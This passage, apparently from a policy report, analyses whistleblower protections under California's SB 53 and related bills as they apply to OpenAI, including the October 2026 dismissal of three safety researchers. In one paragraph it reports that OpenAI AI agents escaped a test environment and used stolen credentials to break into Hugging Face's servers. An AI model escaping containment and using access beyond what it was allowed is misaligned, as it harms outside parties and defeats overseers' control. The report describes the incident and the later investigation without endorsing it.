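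AIWI's assessment presents the two-day and 30-day deadlines as commitments to anyone who reports, but the policy sets them out only under misconduct. The same is true of a follow-up that OpenAI may make 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases to ask whether the person who reported has suffered retaliation.

The tester could try to get the misconduct deadlines by alleging a breach of law, because failing to follow a framework published under SB 53 is one. She would need to cite OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company has designated for SB 53. The reporting policy mentions the Preparedness Framework, which overlaps with that document but can go beyond what the law requires, so a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone might not violate SB 53.

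None of this proves that OpenAI is breaking the law. SB 53 requires monthly updates and quarterly reports, but it does not require a public policy that describes them. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may provide both under internal procedures. AIWI also notes that the policy does not commit to an annual notice of rights, but a company can give that notice separately or put up a poster instead. The omissions still matter because an employee who has read only the policy would not know that a monthly update was due, and so would not notice a missing one.

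### Where the policy goes further than the law

SB 53 would let OpenAI restrict its anonymous channel to covered employees. OpenAI's policy has no such restriction, which AIWI calls commendable. The wider access should also make anonymous reporters harder to identify, since a report could have come from anyone in the company.

The 2024 policy prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of someone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 policy drops that sentence. OpenAI now says that it cannot access metadata that would identify the person and will respect requests for anonymity. This addresses technical tracing, but it is a weaker promise about whether managers may try to identify the person in other ways.

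The policy forbids retaliation against contractors as well as employees, including when they report harms far below SB 53's threshold. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief, so it might not protect the tester who passed on a lunchtime rumour. But she would only need to reasonably believe that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", which is much easier to show than reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk.

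These extra promises may be hard to enforce in court. AIWI warns that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they say so explicitly, and that American technology companies typically employ people on terms that preserve management's full discretion. A contractor who lost his work after warning of a modest danger could show that OpenAI had broken its promises, but he might not have a legal claim. S. 1792 would give him one if his warning met the bill's test.

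### How outsiders rate the policy

AIWI first evaluated the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for such systems, and a San Francisco employment lawyer. AIWI sent OpenAI its findings, then checked the 2026 policy against them. It judged that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It called the 2026 policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

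OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the findings, so they may have had little to do with the improvements. The assessment was also preliminary and covered only what OpenAI had put in writing. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was from Legal, HR and senior executives, and it found confidentiality rules on sharing a whistleblower's identity only in the EU appendix.

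The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies' whistleblowing policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*. It scored each company from 0 to 10 on many criteria, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The scores were published in November 2025, so they concern OpenAI's earlier policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
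|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigations | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Meta scored 2.2 overall, xAI 1.0 and the three Chinese companies 0.5 or less. The differences among the top three are too small to be meaningful, and the individual criteria are more informative. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible, against 2 for Google and 0 for Anthropic. It scored 3 for the range of people protected, while Google and Anthropic both scored 10. In its Future of Life Institute survey response, OpenAI listed current employees and contractors as protected, but not former employees, suppliers or people who help a whistleblower. The 2026 revision protects people who help someone else raise a concern, but outside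 the EU it does not mention former employees.

At least one of OpenAI's scores looks too generous. The institute gave it 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed, but the 2024 policy protected reports to government agencies and did not mention the media. OpenAI had said in the survey that it fully protected external disclosure, though its attached note mentioned only agencies. Under the 2026 policy, going public may be protected in limited circumstances, but only in the EU appendix, where European law requires it.

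### Whether staff trust the line

The policy doesn't say how many people use the Integrity Line or what happens to their reports. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it assessed a 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

The available evidence on trust comes from AI company staff in general. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal linked to AIWI's campaign, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. But they do suggest why a ban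 on retaliation may not reassure everyone, since an employee would struggle to prove that being given a dull assignment or left out of a meeting was punishment.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, was much less positive about OpenAI after the October dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), he and two co-authors accused the company of policing its safety staff but not its own behaviour.

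Staff may have no more confidence in the government's ability to handle a report than in their employer's. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. It does not give the number of respondents. California's Attorney General has since announced plans to hire an AI expert, which might help. For now, an OpenAI employee who distrusts the Integrity Line may see little point in calling the state's hotline instead.

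## OpenAI's positions on the bills and the dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked for an alternative way to comply with SB 53 in 2025, and called for mandatory national AI rules in September 2026. Its main concern throughout was which government should regulate advanced AI, and how. None of the main changes it sought concerned whistleblowers. Three weeks after the September call, it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers say they were doing their jobs. Even if they were, they could lose a claim under SB 53, because the law protects only certain reports to certain people.

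### From SB 1047 to national rules

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's opposition to SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener in August 2024. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. He also said that a patchwork of state laws would slow developers down and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and founders out of California.

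These objections were not about the bill's whistleblower section, and they apply poorly to it. States have long written their own employment law, and California's section 1102.5 already applied to OpenAI's staff there. A right to warn the state's Attorney General about a dangerous model would have added to that law without regulating how OpenAI built its models.

Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI researchers, replied that week and did address whistleblowers. They recalled OpenAI's exit agreements and alleged that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They answered the federal argument by saying that Congress was unwilling to pass meaningful AI rules and could override California's law if that changed. The slow progress of S. 1792 since then supports their point about Congress's unwillingness.

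That month, Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish work about the risks of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks). OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The company took a different approach to SB 53. It wrote to Governor Newsom's office while legislators were still negotiating the bill, and a former AI policy researcher posted the letter on X in early September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, alleges that OpenAI was trying to weaken the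 bill's requirements.

That request would have affected whistleblowers indirectly. Suppose a developer had signed a federal agreement and then released a model without the transparency report that SB 53 requires. If California treated the developer as compliant anyway, an employee who reported the missing report might have had no legal violation to cite. The separate protection for warnings of catastrophic danger would probably still have applied, depending on how legislators worded the exemption.

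After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company had since pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed.

The call for national rules came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, on 9 September 2026. He asked Congress to require:

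- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity
- clear rules on reporting incidents
- monitoring for misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment

OpenAI also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protections for children who use chatbots. Whistleblower protection is not on Lehane's list or among the subjects of the four bills. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states build a baseline that Congress can later adopt nationally. In 2024 Kwon wanted states to leave the regulation of frontier models to Congress. OpenAI still wants a national standard, but it now treats state laws as a way to get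 one.

At a meeting with lawmakers in Washington on 15 September, Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of that kind.

None of this shows what OpenAI thinks of S. 1792 or the defense bill amendment, since a company can leave a measure off its list of requests without opposing it. But Lehane's proposals would make S. 1792 more useful if Congress passed both, because the bill would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law. If federal law required written notice each time a model got around its security controls, an employee could report a missing notice without showing that anyone was in danger. Regulators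 would need such reports because a company that fails to give notice is unlikely to admit it.

### The dismissals

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

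On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said the company dismissed them because an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also posted online. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the working norms of the time. Much of their work concerned monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice if it is planning something harmful. The table combines the letter with each person's public statements about the reason OpenAI gave.

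| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitorability; technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the relevant policies |
| Balesni | Alignment evaluations and monitorability; also worked on the investigation | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
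| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, and IT failed to remove the access when she asked |

Wang gave the most detailed account. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox, with nothing to show which were addressed to her. She said she accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

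The researchers also denied being the source for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model and designs that might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them or given them a chance to respond.

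Most of the letter is about OpenAI's future conduct. The three asked the company to stop making models harder to monitor, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups, and to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the organisation. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to give auditors less access.

OpenAI answered the next day, saying that the three had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

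In a post Forlini quotes, Korbak says the company did make that link, but gave him the reason only orally. The two accounts are less contradictory than they look, because OpenAI might regard something Korbak sent to METR as mishandled information, while he regards the same message as part of his job. The dispute would then be about what he sent and what the rules were at the time.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* later reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information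 outside the company. Automatic deletion alone is weak evidence of a leak, because people also use it for ordinary privacy.

Critics saw a conflict between the dismissals and OpenAI's promises. Koch and his co-authors pointed out that on 12 September Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. The timing does not prove bad faith, because a company can welcome evaluators and still insist on deciding what they receive. But it makes clear rules more important, and the researchers say OpenAI had not finished writing them.

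### Congress asks for an explanation

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that the lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

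Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers said that OpenAI's 31 August reply to a previous letter from Casar did not mention these warnings, and they asked the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

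OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. KFGO reported that she called that "absolutely false". Her case would be hard to bring under SB 53's danger provision, because the kinds of catastrophe the act lists do not include harm to children from sexual content, however serious. She would have a better chance under section 1102.5 if she had told a manager that the launch would break a particular law.

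### How the law would apply

The three researchers could rely mainly on SB 53 and section 1102.5. S. 1792 is still a bill, so it could help them only if Congress passed it and applied it to past dismissals.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably have little trouble showing that they were covered employees. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people could still monitor OpenAI's models, and both worked on the response to a security breach. Wang's programme assessed whether systems were safe. Even if a court limited SB 53's protection to the safety team, it would probably include Korbak and Balesni, and Wang would have a good argument for being included.

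The greater difficulty is that they spoke to METR and Redwood Research, which are private organisations. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 lists outside evaluators among the recipients of a protected disclosure. Even if Korbak told METR something alarming and accurate about a model, and OpenAI dismissed him for that, neither text would protect the disclosure. If he had OpenAI's permission to share it, the dismissal would look unfair, but SB 53 does not forbid unfair dismissals in general.

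A claim would therefore have to rest on something the researchers told their managers, a colleague with authority to act, or the government. Some of the conversations they describe might qualify. Balesni says he discussed commitments on monitorability with board members and senior executives. Korbak investigated why monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's newest models and probably told colleagues what he found.

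Much would depend on what they said in those conversations. If Balesni told his manager that monitorability was declining across the industry, a court would probably find the warning too general. He would have a much stronger case if he had said that a particular model could carry out a major cyberattack without anyone at OpenAI noticing. He would also need reasonable cause to expect harm large enough to meet SB 53's threshold.

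Reporting a breach of law would be easier because it would not require an estimate of casualties. A researcher might have told a manager that OpenAI was skipping monitoring promised in its published safety framework, or had failed to report a critical safety incident to the state on time. Section 1102.5 would protect either report if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe it. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. That does not establish a violation of SB 53, because its deadlines cover only reports to the authorities about incidents that meet the act's definition of a critical safety incident.

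According to the House Democrats' letter, two employees warned executives about a specific failure in the testing of specific models. A promising internal report might look like this. If OpenAI committed to that monitoring in its published framework, the employees' warning may also have disclosed a breach of law. Emails and meeting notes could show whether Korbak, Wang or Balesni gave a similar warning, to whom and when.

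The date could help them, because SB 497 creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer dismisses a worker within 90 days of certain reports, including those covered by section 1102.5. For a dismissal on 1 October, the 90 days began on 3 July, so the presumption would cover almost any report about the July breach. OpenAI could still rebut it with evidence of another reason for the dismissal.

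Wang was honest in telling an executive that she had opened the wrong email, but she was not reporting a danger or a breach of law. She has said the dismissals send a message to anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups. To bring a whistleblower claim, she would have to show that she had raised a protected concern herself on another occasion and that it contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then use the email incident as part of its defence.

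If any of the three proved that a protected report had contributed to the decision to dismiss them, the burden of proof would pass to OpenAI, and its public references to "clear policies" would not meet it. The company would have to produce the policies, show that they were in force at the time, and identify how each researcher broke them. The researchers' claim that the rules for the investigation were still developing would matter most here, and instructions from Korbak's managers about METR could settle much of that dispute. A court would also look at how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material.

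Because the Signal messages were deleted, OpenAI might be unable to prove that they contained model designs, and the researchers might be unable to prove that they did not. Greenblatt could testify about what he received, and any surviving drafts or documents could help confirm his account. But even if the researchers proved that the messages were harmless, they would not win under SB 53 unless they had made a protected report elsewhere.

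S. 1792 would ease some of these problems if it were law, because it has no casualty threshold. A researcher who had warned a manager about poor monitoring could cite the executives' reported reply that tests had to move fast as evidence that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately.
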